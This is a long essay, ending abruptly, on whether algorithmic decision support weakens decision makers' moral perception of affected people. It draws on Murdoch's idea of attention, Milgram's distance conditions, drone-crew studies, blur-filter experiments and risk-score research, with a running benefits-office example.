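# Does Delegating Decisions to Algorithms Weaken Moral Perception of the People Affected?

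## Moral perception, delegation and what erosion would mean

Public agencies, courts, hospitals, banks and armies use software to help decide what happens to people. Programs estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, rank patients who need a kidney, and flag welfare claims as possible fraud. In most cases a person (the decision maker) still makes or approves the decision, and someone else (the affected person) lives with the result.

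Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers worry that the software changes the decision maker. An official who works from a score may see less of the person behind it, feel less responsible for what happens, and find it easier to do harm. These are separate worries, though people usually state them as one, and one can be true without the others. An official might feel as responsible as before but notice much less, or notice everything and still stop the payment.

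Moral perception means noticing the features of a situation that matter morally, such as someone's need, fear or vulnerability, before judging what to do.

### Seeing before judging

The idea of moral perception owes most to the British philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch (1919–1999). "I can only choose within the world I can see," she wrote, in a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Iris Murdoch*. She was objecting to leading moral philosophers at Oxford in the 1950s, especially R. M. Hare, who assumed that everyone faces the same facts and that morality begins when a person chooses what to do about them. Murdoch thought this left out most of moral life.

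Murdoch's best-known example is a mother-in-law, M, who believes that her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, pert, brusque and "tiresomely juvenile", but behaves well towards her and lets none of this show. M then admits to herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as simple rather than vulgar, and youthful rather than childish. Murdoch supposes that D has by now moved away or died, so the change can't be explained by D's conduct or seen in M's. Murdoch thinks M has still done something moral by paying attention to D. She took the term "attention" from the French philosopher Simone Weil and used it to mean "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality".

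M can look again at D in memory, even when D is absent. Moral perception in this sense does not require seeing the person, so a clerk who decides from a file can have it or lack it.

Lawrence Blum, a philosopher who took up Murdoch's ideas, set his example in a subway car instead of a family. *Attentional Moral Perception* (Vance and Werner, 2022) quotes it at length. John and Joan are seated while other passengers stand, including a woman in her thirties with two fairly full shopping bags. John knows she is there, but Joan is also aware that she is uncomfortable. Nothing in the example suggests that John is callous, and he might well give up his seat if somebody pointed out the bags.

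In *Moral perception and particularity* (1994), Blum concludes more generally that a person may test her principles for impartiality and deliberate expertly, yet her principles and skill "may be for naught" if she does not see the situation as a moral one or misreads its character. *Mistakes We Make* (2002), a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, divides moral judgment into recognition, deliberation and decision, and places perceptual failure at recognition, before deliberation begins. Suppose John sincerely believes that one should help people in discomfort when it takes little effort, and applies this principle correctly whenever he recognizes discomfort. He may still keep his seat because he fails to notice that someone is uncomfortable. He cannot find this mistake by checking his reasoning, because it happened before he began to reason.

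Vance and Werner's account would explain what Joan has that John lacks without appealing to a special moral sense. They argue that ordinary perceptual attention tends to go to "moral difference-makers", the features of a scene that make a moral difference in that scene, and that shifting a person's attention can shift the person's judgment. A wince is such a feature, and so is a red traffic light if a car has just gone through it and hit someone. On this account, a perceptive person is good at noticing relevant features that others overlook, recognizing that a situation calls for moral thought, and getting the features right, for example whether a stranger really is suffering. Philosophers also dispute whether anyone can perceive wrongness itself, as one perceives a cat on a mat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* reviews that debate, but noticing a wince does not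 depend on its outcome.

Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, accepts this much and cites a laboratory finding in support. When an arrow on a screen draws people's attention to where a target will appear, they report the target's details more accurately than when the arrow draws their attention elsewhere. Attention is selective, so directing it towards one thing takes it away from others. Hutton also points out that attention has limits, because much that matters morally cannot be perceived. For example, a listener cannot recognize a racist dog whistle without knowing something about the society in which the speaker uses it.

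### Four degrees of delegation

A caseworker in a benefits office might have to decide whether to suspend a family's payments after a fraud-detection program flags a mismatch between the mother's declared earnings and her employer's payroll record. A suspension would stop the money for some weeks while investigators look into the claim. One page of the forty-page file is a letter in which a hospital states that the younger child was an in-patient that month and that the mother swapped her shifts at short notice. The letter suggests an innocent explanation for the mismatch. It also means that a suspension would harm this family more than most.

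Delegation means handing part or all of such a decision to a machine. The same office could take the machine's advice, let it act alone, or do something in between.

| Degree of delegation | What the caseworker gets | What the caseworker still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A fraud risk of 87 out of 100 | How much the number should count, and what to do |
| Recommendation | Advice to suspend, with or without reasons | Whether to follow the advice |
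| Restricted set of options | Two buttons, "suspend" and "refer for investigation" | Which button to press |
| Machine acting on instructions | A system that suspends claims by itself | The goal, rule or threshold that the system follows |

When software provides a score, a recommendation or a restricted menu, a human still performs the final act. Such software is usually called decision support.

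Some American courts use a score of this sort. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) describes COMPAS, a program that predicts, among other things, whether a defendant will be rearrested within two years. ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS made as many mistakes about white defendants as about black ones, but that the mistakes about black defendants more often went against them. A judge cannot see this pattern in one defendant's score. COMPAS and the fraud flag are both what Bonnefon and colleagues call "implicit moral machines", programs whose errors can harm people even though nobody has programmed moral values into them.

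Recommendations vary more than the table suggests. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) tested AI advice on 18 moral dilemmas and found that the advice influenced people's judgments more when it included moral reasons. Advice with reasons had about as much influence as social pressure from other humans.

A restricted menu instead limits what a person can do about what she notices. The caseworker with two buttons may fully understand the hospital letter but have no button for "keep paying and phone the mother". *Don't blame me* (2026) varied how many actions a person overseeing an intelligent system could select, and that number alone changed how participants judged the person's moral responsibility.

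Once a machine acts on instructions, the caseworker may never open the file. Bonnefon and colleagues call machines "moral proxies", which people send to act for them and can also use to disguise or whitewash conduct they would rather not take responsibility for. At this degree of delegation, the people who delegate do not see any individual family. The person who sets the threshold can still think about how it will affect families in general, but that takes imagination more than noticing.

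An office can move between these degrees of delegation without changing the software. If a manager decides that caseworkers must suspend every claim scoring above 80, a program that only produces scores is in practice making the decision, and the caseworker's signature is a formality.

### Noticing, feeling, responsibility and action

Researchers who study the caseworker's situation measure different things, and treating one as a stand-in for another causes much confusion.

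Researchers can measure what she notices by checking whether she opened the page with the hospital letter, whether she can recall the child an hour later, and whether she mentions the illness when someone asks her what was important in the file.

They can also measure what she feels for the family, for instance by asking her to rate her concern or the mother's capacity to think and feel. (Dehumanization is seeing a person as having less of that capacity than a full human being.) Jennifer Lyn Wright, in the volume of the *Review Journal of Political Philosophy* that Wisnewski edited (2007), gives a reason for distinguishing such feelings from noticing. In her example, Joan watches some boys kick an old dog that cannot defend itself. Joan disapproves because she sees that the boys are being cruel, so the seeing explains the feeling and cannot be identical with it. Joan could also, without contradiction,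 see the cruelty and feel nothing. Wright is arguing against the philosopher Daniel Jacobson, who treats talk of "seeing" cruelty as a way of talking about cultivated emotion.

Even if Wright is correct, feeling may lead people to revise a moral belief when noticing alone would not. Hutton's example is Leo Tolstoy, who as a young man believed that human progress could justify capital punishment, but gave up the belief after watching an execution in Paris. Tolstoy already knew what a guillotine does and had learned no new fact, so Hutton concludes that the change came from emotion. Applied to the benefits office, the argument implies that a caseworker who notices everything but feels nothing could apply the existing rules very well and never discover that one of them is bad.

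A further question is responsibility, or whether she regards the suspension as her own doing. *Don't blame me* found that the number of selectable actions affected participants' judgments of the overseer's moral responsibility (H = 98.87, p < .001), the accuracy of their decisions (H = 128.88, p < .001) and the time they took (H = 28.79, p < .001). H is a statistic for comparing ranked data across groups, and a large value means that the groups differ. It does not show which group scored higher, or whether people decided worse because they felt less responsible, or the reverse. The number of actions may have affected each outcome separately.

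Finally, her actions are the easiest of these to count, but a researcher can learn the least about perception from them alone. Some flagged families have committed fraud, and suspending their benefit may be right. Sharp perception also doesn't guarantee decent conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Julius King, a character in one of Murdoch's novels, who sees other people's vanity very accurately and uses it to hurt them.

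Inattention can also turn out to do no harm. Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, imagine a babysitter who stares at a phone all evening while the child, who has put herself to bed, is asleep. A watchful babysitter would have done nothing different, yet the one with the phone was negligent. They infer that people can owe each other attention for its own sake, though they allow that some readers will not share the intuition. A caseworker who clears the flag without opening the file is in the same position as the babysitter. Anyone who cares only about outcomes still has grounds to object, because the caseworker will treat the next file the same way and the next family may be harmed.

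### When a change counts as erosion

To say that moral perception has eroded is to say that it has become worse, which requires a standard of better and worse. Some changes are easy to judge. Katsafanas (2024), in *Depth, Articulacy, and the Ego*, describes a bored and disaffected man who reads websites that blame women for men's sexual frustration, until a colleague he had thought unremarkable begins to look oppressive to him. Few people would consider that change neutral.

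Murdoch's example of M and D is a harder case. Katsafanas points out that M's later picture of D is kinder, but that Murdoch gives no reason to think it is more accurate, and that impartial observers might have agreed with M's earlier view. Some of Murdoch's readers reply that, on her view, love reveals a person as she really is. Katsafanas answers with Murdoch's own remark that love is "the source of our greatest errors", and reads her as freeing people from defective ways of seeing without offering a test for the correct one.

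That is enough for empirical research. An experimenter can put a hospital letter in a file and count how many caseworkers find it, or check whether they understood it. Experiments can therefore detect whether people notice less, become less accurate, or report different feelings. They mostly cannot test Murdoch's fuller ideal, because nobody knows how to measure a just and loving gaze.

To attribute a loss of moral perception to the algorithm, a researcher has to compare the same decision with and without it. The researcher can randomly assign caseworkers to see a family's file either with the flag or without it. Comparing an office that bought the software with one that did not gives much weaker evidence, since the two probably differ in caseload, staffing and management. A flag is also a warning that something about the claim looks odd, and a tip from a colleague would make a caseworker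 suspicious too. A third group that gets the same warning from a human would separate the effect of being warned from the effect of being warned by a machine. The finding in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* is a reason to include this group. If reasoned advice from an AI sways people about as much as pressure from other humans, much of the influence may have little to do with machines.

The comparison also needs a realistic picture of people working without algorithms. A clerk with a paper file is already distant from the family it describes. Theories of moral distance, meaning separation in space, procedure or description that makes an affected person count for less, apply to paper files as much as to software. In *When the State Meets the Street*, Bernardo Zacka, a political theorist who did fieldwork among frontline welfare staff, examines an "erosion of moral sensibility" among them and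 finds its causes in the job itself. In an earlier paper, he argued that the pressures of everyday work gradually push such officials into "reductive moral dispositions". The book describes three, according to the LSE Review of Books (2018): indifference, caregiving and enforcement. The indifferent official retreats behind supposedly inflexible rules and stops noticing relevant differences between cases. This is very close to the effect critics fear from the fraud flag, but it occurs without one.

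Most people seem to imagine a better human decision-maker than the one they would get. Bonnefon and colleagues cite a representative German survey in which respondents guessed that human experts are wrong 20 to 30 percent of the time when predicting loan defaults or reoffending, but wanted machines to be wrong less than 10 percent of the time. Human experts are probably wrong more often than respondents guessed. Patients also resist medical AI because they expect it to miss what is particular about them, without asking how well their doctors take it into account.

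Human perception can also be prejudiced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy faults Murdoch for tracing failures of attention to private fantasy and ego while neglecting the stereotypes people absorb from society about race, class or the residents of certain neighborhoods. A caseworker with no software may look at an address and stop reading. According to Bonnefon and colleagues, there is growing evidence that groups who fear biased treatment from humans are among the least opposed to letting machines decide. A fair experiment would compare the algorithm's flag with a caseworker who has a heavy workload, ordinary prejudices and ten minutes for the file, since a comparison with an ideally attentive caseworker will find erosion almost automatically.

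To count as erosion, the loss must also last. Suppose the caseworkers with the flag overlook the hospital letter, and the researcher then removes the flag. If they notice such a letter in the next file, the flag had only diverted their attention, and a redesigned screen might fix that. But if they have worked with flags for a year and keep missing such letters in plain paper files, while colleagues who never had flags still find them, their ability has weakened, and changing the screen will not restore it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor's thesis of moral deskilling concerns this lasting loss through lack of practice.

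Schuster and Lazar explain why this could happen by comparing good attention to a bicycle mechanic's skill. Both develop through practice against a standard, and the available tools shape them. A mechanic who has always had a chain-breaking tool will be clumsy with a hammer and punch. By the same reasoning, a caseworker who has always had the flag may never have learned to pick out the letter that matters from forty pages.

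Showing that delegation erodes moral perception takes repeated measurement over months or years, and few researchers have done this even for ordinary thinking. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) searched the literature up to August 2025 for studies reporting harm to attention, memory and reasoning. Because the review looked for negative findings, its total does not measure the balance of harm and benefit. Of the 584 empirical papers it gathered, 21 dealt with AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. Most papers in the whole collection are one-off studies of around a hundred participants. Such a study can detect a caseworker's attention slipping while an algorithm's flag is on the screen, but it cannot show whether the slip becomes permanent, because it does not follow the same caseworker over time.

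## Distance from the affected person and its effect on empathy

A caseworker who decides from a file has usually never met the family, whether or not a program has flagged the claim. Sociologists and psychologists studied the effects of this separation long before benefits offices used software, and current arguments about algorithms and empathy draw heavily on two of them, Zygmunt Bauman and Stanley Milgram.

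### Bureaucracy and the shock generator

In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued that modern administration had made genocide possible, against the view that genocide is a relapse from civilization into barbarism. Many of the people who contributed scheduled trains, kept lists or signed orders, and never saw anyone die. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* (Villegas-Galaviz and Martin, 2023) builds its own theory on Bauman's. It quotes his view that hurting someone is difficult within reach of touch, easier when the victim can only be seen, easier still when the victim can only be heard, and takes little effort once the victim is out of sight and earshot.

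Bauman also blamed the way organizations divide work. An official who performs one step of a long procedure cannot easily see what the step leads to, and may never ask. Bauman counted bureaucracy among the "moral sleeping pills". In his account, the official doesn't struggle with her conscience because she no longer sees the act as a moral matter. His thesis is therefore about moral perception, since the failure occurs before any deliberation.

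*Drone Personnel* (2017), an article on military drone crews, finds a similar idea in Hannah Arendt's report on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organized deportations to the death camps. Both writers thought that technology and technical language helped administrators and doctors take part in murder. Their accounts fit officials at desks better than they fit the police units and death squads that shot more than a million Jews at close range. Closeness is at best an obstacle to cruelty, and other pressures can overcome it.

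In the early 1960s, the Yale psychologist Milgram recruited men for what he said was a study of memory and told them to give another man, the "learner", a stronger electric shock after each mistake. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. In the first version he reported (Milgram, 1963), the learner sat in another room, out of sight. Of 40 participants, 26 continued to the highest shock and 14 stopped earlier.

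Milgram then brought the learner closer. The first four rates in the table below come from Macmillan's textbook table *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*, and the last comes from a summary by Miller (2014).

| Position of the learner | Participants who gave the highest shock |
|---|---|
| Another room, no sound (pilot study) | 100% |
| Another room, pounds on the wall and then falls silent | 65% |
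| Another room, protests aloud | 62.5% |
| Same room | 40% |
| Same room, participant has to touch him | 30% |

In Milgram's obedience experiments, participants were told to give a "learner" what they believed were electric shocks. They obeyed almost as often when they could hear him protest as when they could only hear him pound on the wall. Obedience fell by more than a third when he sat in the same room.

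Another condition in the textbook table fits Bauman's point about divided work. When participants did not have to deliver the shock themselves, 92.5 percent stayed to the end, 30 percentage points more than in the version with spoken protests. Moving the learner into the room lowered obedience by 22.5 points from that same version. An organization may therefore weaken people's resistance more by splitting a harmful task into parts than by keeping the victim out of sight.

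These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb told Medical Xpress (2024) that only men took part in the distance conditions, and that Milgram ran them as separate experiments at different times. Something other than distance could therefore have changed between them. Bringing the learner into the room also let him see the participant, so some men may have stopped more out of embarrassment than sympathy. In addition, the orders came from a man in the room, and no participant used a machine that gave advice.

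### Moral buffers and two kinds of distance

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied Milgram's results to computer interfaces. She warned that decision support that can harm people may involve a "moral buffer", an artifact or process that lets people distance themselves from their actions. She took two explanations for the effect of distance from Milgram. The first is a lack of empathic cues, as when a bomber's crew know that their bombs will cause suffering but don't feel it. The second is that people stop thinking about the victim at all, which Milgram called a narrowing of the cognitive field. Either one alone could affect a caseworker, since feeling and noticing can fail separately.

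Cummings's main examples are weapon interfaces. She describes missiles that can strike from more than 1,000 miles away and newer weapons that an operator can redirect in flight within minutes. She also reproduces a graph by Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist, in which resistance to killing is highest in hand-to-hand combat and lowest for bomber and artillery crews. Grossman reported virtually no refusals to fire from a great distance. But the graph has no numbers on its axes, and bomber crews differ from infantrymen in many ways besides distance. They work in teams, and an individual's hesitation is harder to see than in a bayonet charge.

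One of Cummings's examples is a program for planning missile strikes whose help function was represented by a cheerful cartoon dog. She thought the dog could further detach planners from the deaths their strikes would cause. This is plausible, but she did not test it by giving some planners the dog and others a plain menu. Her article argues from other people's findings, and she misreports one of them. She writes that 70 percent of Milgram's participants refused when they could see the learner, but that is the figure for participants who had to touch him. When the learner was only in the same room, 60 percent refused.

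The buffer differs from what the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves not to feel guilty about doing something they would otherwise condemn. Cummings thinks a buffer can lead to disengagement. It can also make disengagement unnecessary, because someone who does not see the harm feels no need to justify it. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin make a similar distinction, describing moral distance as an actual separation that keeps a person from understanding the whole moral situation.

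"Moral Distance, AI, and the Ethics of Care" divides moral distance into two kinds, the first of which is proximity distance, or separation in space, time or culture. In one of the paper's examples, Amazon's automated system rated delivery drivers and dismissed them by email. One of the drivers was a mother whom the same app had been rating as "great". A human supervisor would have had to speak to the driver first, and might have driven the route and known about conditions the ratings didn't reflect.

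Bureaucratic distance comes from the way an organization works, and has three sources in their scheme. The first is hierarchy, including deference to an AI as if it were an authority. The second is processes so complex, with so many people and programs contributing, that nobody can say who is answerable. The third is what they call principlism, a blind attachment to rules or principles that reduces morality to applying them.

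The division helps show how much distance a fraud flag adds for a caseworker who already works from paper, a question Bauman and Milgram did not face. The flag adds little proximity distance, because she would not have met the mother anyway. It could add a good deal of bureaucratic distance if she defers to the number, cannot tell how the program arrived at it, and treats a threshold as settling the matter. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin consider a more extreme case, writing that AI worsens moral distance because "there is no human in the loop". That is true of the dismissed drivers, but in most decision support a person still makes the decision and may or may not look at the file.

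### Experiments on faces, screens and humanlike machines

Researchers have mostly tested proximity distance, probably because it is easy to create in a laboratory. In *Making Decisions From a Distance* (2015), Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish asked people to advise a young woman about her health, either across a table or by video. The participants thought she was another volunteer, but she worked for the researchers. She asked whether to choose a painless treatment with a 20 to 25 percent chance that the problem would return, or a painful one, without anesthetic, that would almost certainly end it. She also asked whether to add a drug that had an 85 percent chance of giving her two more years without symptoms and a 15 percent chance of giving her two fewer.

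Across all participants, the medium made no significant difference to the advice. A difference appeared only when the researchers considered whether participants defined themselves through their relationships (an interdependent self-image) or through their own achievements and traits (an independent self-image).

| Share recommending | Face to face | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Risky drug, interdependent self-image | 66% | 100% |
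| Risky drug, independent self-image | 66% | 47% |
| Painful treatment, interdependent self-image | 44% | 91% |
| Painful treatment, independent self-image | 91% | 84% |

Both differences among interdependent people were statistically significant (p = .04 for the drug and p = .02 for the treatment). Independent people showed small differences in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance.

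This is weak support for the theory. The researchers recruited 74 people but dropped 28 who had grown suspicious of the woman or failed an attention check, which left 46, or about a dozen for each combination of medium and self-image. They split the sample at the middle of an independence scale, so "interdependent" participants were only those who scored low on independence. It is also unclear whether the video group gave worse advice. On average, the risky drug would give the woman 1.4 more years without symptoms (0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 2). And 91 percent of the independent participants recommended the painful treatment while sitting opposite her, so recommending it does not by itself show that someone saw her less fully as a person.

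In questionnaires, Lee and colleagues found no difference in dehumanization between video and face-to-face conversation. Interdependent participants reported weaker feelings for the woman over video (5 on a seven-point scale, against 6.48 face to face). Yet people looked at her for about the same share of the time in both settings, and participants reported putting more effort into evaluating her situation over video. If the result holds up, people can pay attention to someone over video but feel less for her. The experiment involved no decision support, since the screen only carried the conversation.

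*Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions by altering the appearance of interaction partners* (Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments in which people gave less money to partners whose faces were blurred. Participants played the Dictator Game, in which one person splits a sum of money, here $2, with a partner who has no say. In the first experiment, 200 people played ten rounds each and saw either normal or blurred photographs of their partners. Blurred partners received about 14 cents less per round. In the second, 211 people each saw both kinds of photograph, and the gap grew to 29 cents. In the third, 200 people held a 30-second video call with each partner before deciding, while a filter blurred some of the faces live. Blurred partners received 17 cents less.

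Pooling the three experiments, Köbis and colleagues estimate that blurring made people about 15 percent more selfish. This is much firmer evidence than the medical advice, because the effect appeared in every experiment and the researchers paid out real money for one of the rounds. The larger gap in the second experiment may be partly due to players seeing both kinds of picture and guessing what the researchers were testing. Players also had a financial motive to be selfish because they kept whatever they withheld from their partners, whereas a caseworker who suspends a benefit keeps none of it. The experiments did not test decision support either, since the filter changed a partner's appearance and gave no advice about the split.

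Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, studied a different route, in which the AI does not act as an intermediary between two people. People see machines as having some mind, but less than humans have. When a machine seems socially and emotionally skilled, people place it closer to the human category, and their idea of what humans are like shifts a little towards the machine. Kim and McGill call this assimilation. They ran five main studies with participants from an online panel. In the table, d is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

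| Study | Participants | What they saw or read about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | A robot dancing, or the same robot doing parkour | More support for harsh working conditions after the dancing (3.04 against 2.64 out of 7, d = 0.38) |
| 2 | 451 | The same videos, some with a text crediting the robot with X-ray and thermal vision | Dancing raised dehumanization of people when the robot seemed ordinary (d = 0.32) and lowered it when the robot had superhuman vision (d = −0.37) |
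| 3 | 651 | An AI therapist, a diagnostic AI or a survey-analysis program | Dehumanization of people averaged 3.12, 2.92 and 2.86 out of 7 |
| 4 | 280 | An article calling AI emotionally capable, or emotionally limited | 65% against 52% chose an Amazon gift card after reading about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses |
| 5 | 331 | A customer-service assistant that responds to emotions, or one that summarizes customer details | 37% against 50% donated a 25-cent bonus to the mental health of service staff |

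The third study is the most relevant to decision support. Its diagnostic program analyzed scans and patient conversations and proposed treatment plans. Participants thought the program could plan and reason but not feel, and afterwards they dehumanized people no more than those who had read about the survey program did (p = .52). If assimilation is the mechanism, a fraud-detection program, which also shows no feelings, should do little to make a caseworker see the mother as less human. A chatty assistant that sympathized with the caseworker about her workload might do more.

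That inference needs some caution because the survey program was also an AI. Kim and McGill had no comparison group without an AI, so they can conclude that cold analytical ability adds nothing to the effect of a simpler program, but not that analytical programs have no effect. No machine advised participants on a decision in any of the five studies. Participants watched or read about machines and then either rated people in general or made a choice that affected workers. Kim and McGill describe the changes as at least transient, which leaves open whether they last beyond the survey.

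People may also lose status when an algorithm manages them. In *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2023) asked 229 full-time workers how much status their job gave them in the eyes of others, and then how much it would give them if an algorithm replaced their boss. The average fell from 5.14 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.35). A second study, which asked about 200 people about remote data jobs, found a similar drop (d = 0.45). In a third study of the same size, the difference just missed statistical significance (p = .053).

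In the fourth study, some of the 802 participants rated a colleague's status instead of their own. They gave the colleague 4.32 under a human manager and 3.84 under an algorithm. People apparently reason that a job simple enough for a machine to supervise cannot be very demanding. For the fifth study, Jago and colleagues had 202 people invent names for a coffee shop. The language model GPT-3 wrote all the feedback, but half the participants believed a person had written it. Those who believed they had an algorithmic manager felt that the company held them in lower regard (3.17 against 3.63, d = 0.33).

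Losing status is different from being dehumanized, since one can think little of a person's job without doubting that he feels pain. The ratings also come only from people managed by an algorithm or from their colleagues, not from anyone with power over them. The studies concern algorithms that manage people on their own, and Jago and colleagues leave those that assist a human manager to future research. Their result gives reason to ask whether a caseworker thinks less of claimants because a program has sorted them, but nobody in these studies was in the caseworker's position.

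None of these experiments had a program give participants a score or recommendation about the person whose fate they were deciding. They therefore barely test bureaucratic distance, which is the main kind of distance a fraud flag would add. Separate experiments examine how risk scores change what people pay attention to.

### Drone crews, far away and watching

Soldiers usually see less of the people they can kill when they are farther away, but this need not be true of military drone crews. A crew may sit thousands of miles from those people, which on Grossman's scale should make killing very easy, and yet it may watch them for longer and in more detail than an infantryman would.

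The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2013) argues in *Drones, information technology, and distance* that fighting through a screen hides the opponent's vulnerable face and body, which removes a psychological barrier to killing. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin cite him for this claim, but in a later essay he also stresses that cameras have become good enough for operators to see what they are doing to people on the ground. Unlike the crew of a Second World War bomber, operators who track a target also follow the target's daily life. This gives them a chance to develop empathy, which he thinks is a real barrier to killing even from far away.

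Other writers on drones agree that physical distance is a poor guide to operators' moral engagement. *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* argues that operators who see the effects of their strikes in real time may be highly engaged morally, and may therefore risk moral injury, the lasting distress of having done or witnessed something one believes to be wrong. The article does not measure how common this risk is. *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), based on years of contact with French drone crews and on interviews from 2020, describes the remoteness of drone operators as largely a myth. French crews are unusual, however, because France stations them in the theater of war, closer to the fighting than operators who commute to a base at home.

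None of this evidence is experimental, and crews who talk to researchers may be more reflective than those who do not. It still counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which operators care less about the victim with every added mile. What the operator can see of the person, and for how long, seems to matter more than physical distance. If so, software could reduce moral distance as well as increase it. For example, a program that opened the hospital letter as soon as it flagged the mother's claim would bring her closer than a forty-page paper file does.

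Drone crews also show that seeing a person closely does not guarantee a decision to spare them. An operator who has watched a man with his children for weeks may still fire when ordered to, and suffer for it afterwards. Moral injury presupposes that the person noticed and felt what was at stake and went ahead, or at least did not prevent it. Since a better view of the affected person often does not change decisions in war, anyone who hopes it will change them in an office has to explain why. One possible answer is that caseworkers usually have more discretion than soldiers under orders, though this depends on the office.

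### Whether less empathy makes fairer decisions

Unlike all these writers, the psychologist Paul Bloom does not regard a decline in empathy as a loss. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he defines empathy as feeling what another person feels and compares it to a spotlight, because it focuses on one person at a time, most readily someone nearby, attractive or similar to oneself, and leaves out everyone else. Empathy also responds poorly to the number of people affected. People tend to give more to help one person with a name and a face than to help many who appear only as a statistic, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect.

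One of Bloom's examples is an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues in the 1990s. Participants heard about a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment. When the researchers asked them to imagine how she felt, they became more willing to move her ahead of children who needed the treatment more. They had heard only her story, and had not become callous towards the other children.

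If caseworkers at a benefits office interviewed every claimant, a mother who explained herself well might keep her payments while a surly man with an equally good hospital letter lost his, even if nobody meant to be unfair. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin acknowledge that distance can limit favoritism and help an organization keep to consistent standards. Köbis and colleagues likewise note that some employers remove photographs from job applications, and some orchestras hold auditions behind a screen, to keep candidates' appearance from influencing decisions.

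Köbis and colleagues also tried to test whether a visible face distracts people from a greater need elsewhere. After the Dictator Game, participants split another $2 between their partner and the World Food Programme, keeping nothing for themselves. If a visible face is a distraction, blurring it should send more money to the charity. Blurring made no difference in the first experiment, raised the charity's share by about 20 cents in the second, and lowered it by about 23 cents in the third, which used live video. The researchers say they have no convincing explanation. One suggestion is that players in the live version knew their partner was making the same choice about them, and became more generous in the hope of equal treatment. These experiments therefore give more consistent evidence that hiding a face does harm than that it brings a benefit, although a single game with one charity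 is a narrow test of Bloom's claim.

Hiding who people are can also backfire outside the laboratory. In a French trial of anonymous job applications, which the economists Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon reported in 2015, firms that volunteered became less likely to interview minority candidates. One explanation the economists considered is that recruiters had been making allowances for weak points in an application when they could see the applicant's background, and anonymity prevented this.

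Care ethicists would expect distance from the affected person to weaken empathy. Their approach, which began with the work of Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings in the 1980s, judges conduct by how well it responds to the needs of particular people who depend on one another. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin recommend it as a supplement to existing AI ethics. It requires a decision maker to learn about people's circumstances and vulnerabilities and to listen to those who see the matter differently, which they insist does not mean giving way to pity. They give the example of a university that converts foreign grades by formula. In Spain only about one student in twenty receives the top grade. Because the formula treats all numbers alike, it unfairly makes a Spanish applicant look weaker than an equally good one from a country with more generous marking.

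The care ethicists' reply succeeds against anyone who equates fairness with knowing less. It does not need to answer all of Bloom's points, because much of his case concerns sharing another person's feelings, while care ethicists are asking for attention. A caseworker can read the hospital letter closely and understand what a suspension would do to the family without feeling the mother's fear. Bloom recommends compassion guided by reason, which is similar to what care ethicists ask for.

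They still differ over how much a decision maker should know about one person when others are waiting, since time spent on one family's circumstances is unavailable to other families. Context can also introduce prejudice, because a caseworker who reads the whole file will see the family's address as well as the hospital letter. Care ethics offers no rule for which details to consider, and many of its defenders would distrust one.

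An office could hide the mother's name, photograph and address but still show the caseworker her letter. An experiment could vary the photograph and the letter separately, showing different caseworkers one, the other, both or neither. The blur-filter experiments could not do this. In the first two, the photograph was all a player knew about their partner.

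## How scores change what decision makers attend to

A fraud score of 87 can change a caseworker's decision by making her think fraud is more likely. It can also lead her to give the same likelihood of fraud more weight, and so give less weight to the claimant's sick child and weeks without money.

The hospital letter in the file should lower the caseworker's estimate of the risk, and it is also a reason to keep paying even if some risk remains. If she raises her estimate because of the score, she has changed her mind about a fact, and the office bought the software for that purpose. If she starts to give less weight to the harm to the family, her moral attention has shifted, perhaps without her knowing it.

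Either way she suspends more claims, so a researcher can't tell from her decisions alone which change took place. The researcher also has to know how likely she thinks fraud is.

### Green and Chen's experiment

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) divides a decision into two stages. First, the decision maker estimates the likelihood of a bad outcome, such as a defendant missing his trial or being arrested again before it. This estimate is called the perceived risk. She then weighs this risk against everything else that matters, such as the defendant's liberty and the hardship that jail would cause his family.

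Governments that adopt risk scores usually assume that a score affects only the decision maker's estimate of risk. If they are right, two defendants with the same perceived risk should be equally likely to be detained, whether or not the decision maker saw a score.

Green and Chen asked some participants to estimate risk and others to make decisions. They did not ask anyone to do both, because a question about risk would prompt even participants who saw no score to think about risk.

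The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analyzed data from the 2,140 who passed their checks. Of these, 1,040 dealt with defendants awaiting trial and 1,100 with applications for government home improvement loans, which are meant for people who cannot get affordable credit from a bank. Refusing a risky applicant protects public money but defeats part of the program's purpose. A tutorial explained these competing aims to everyone.

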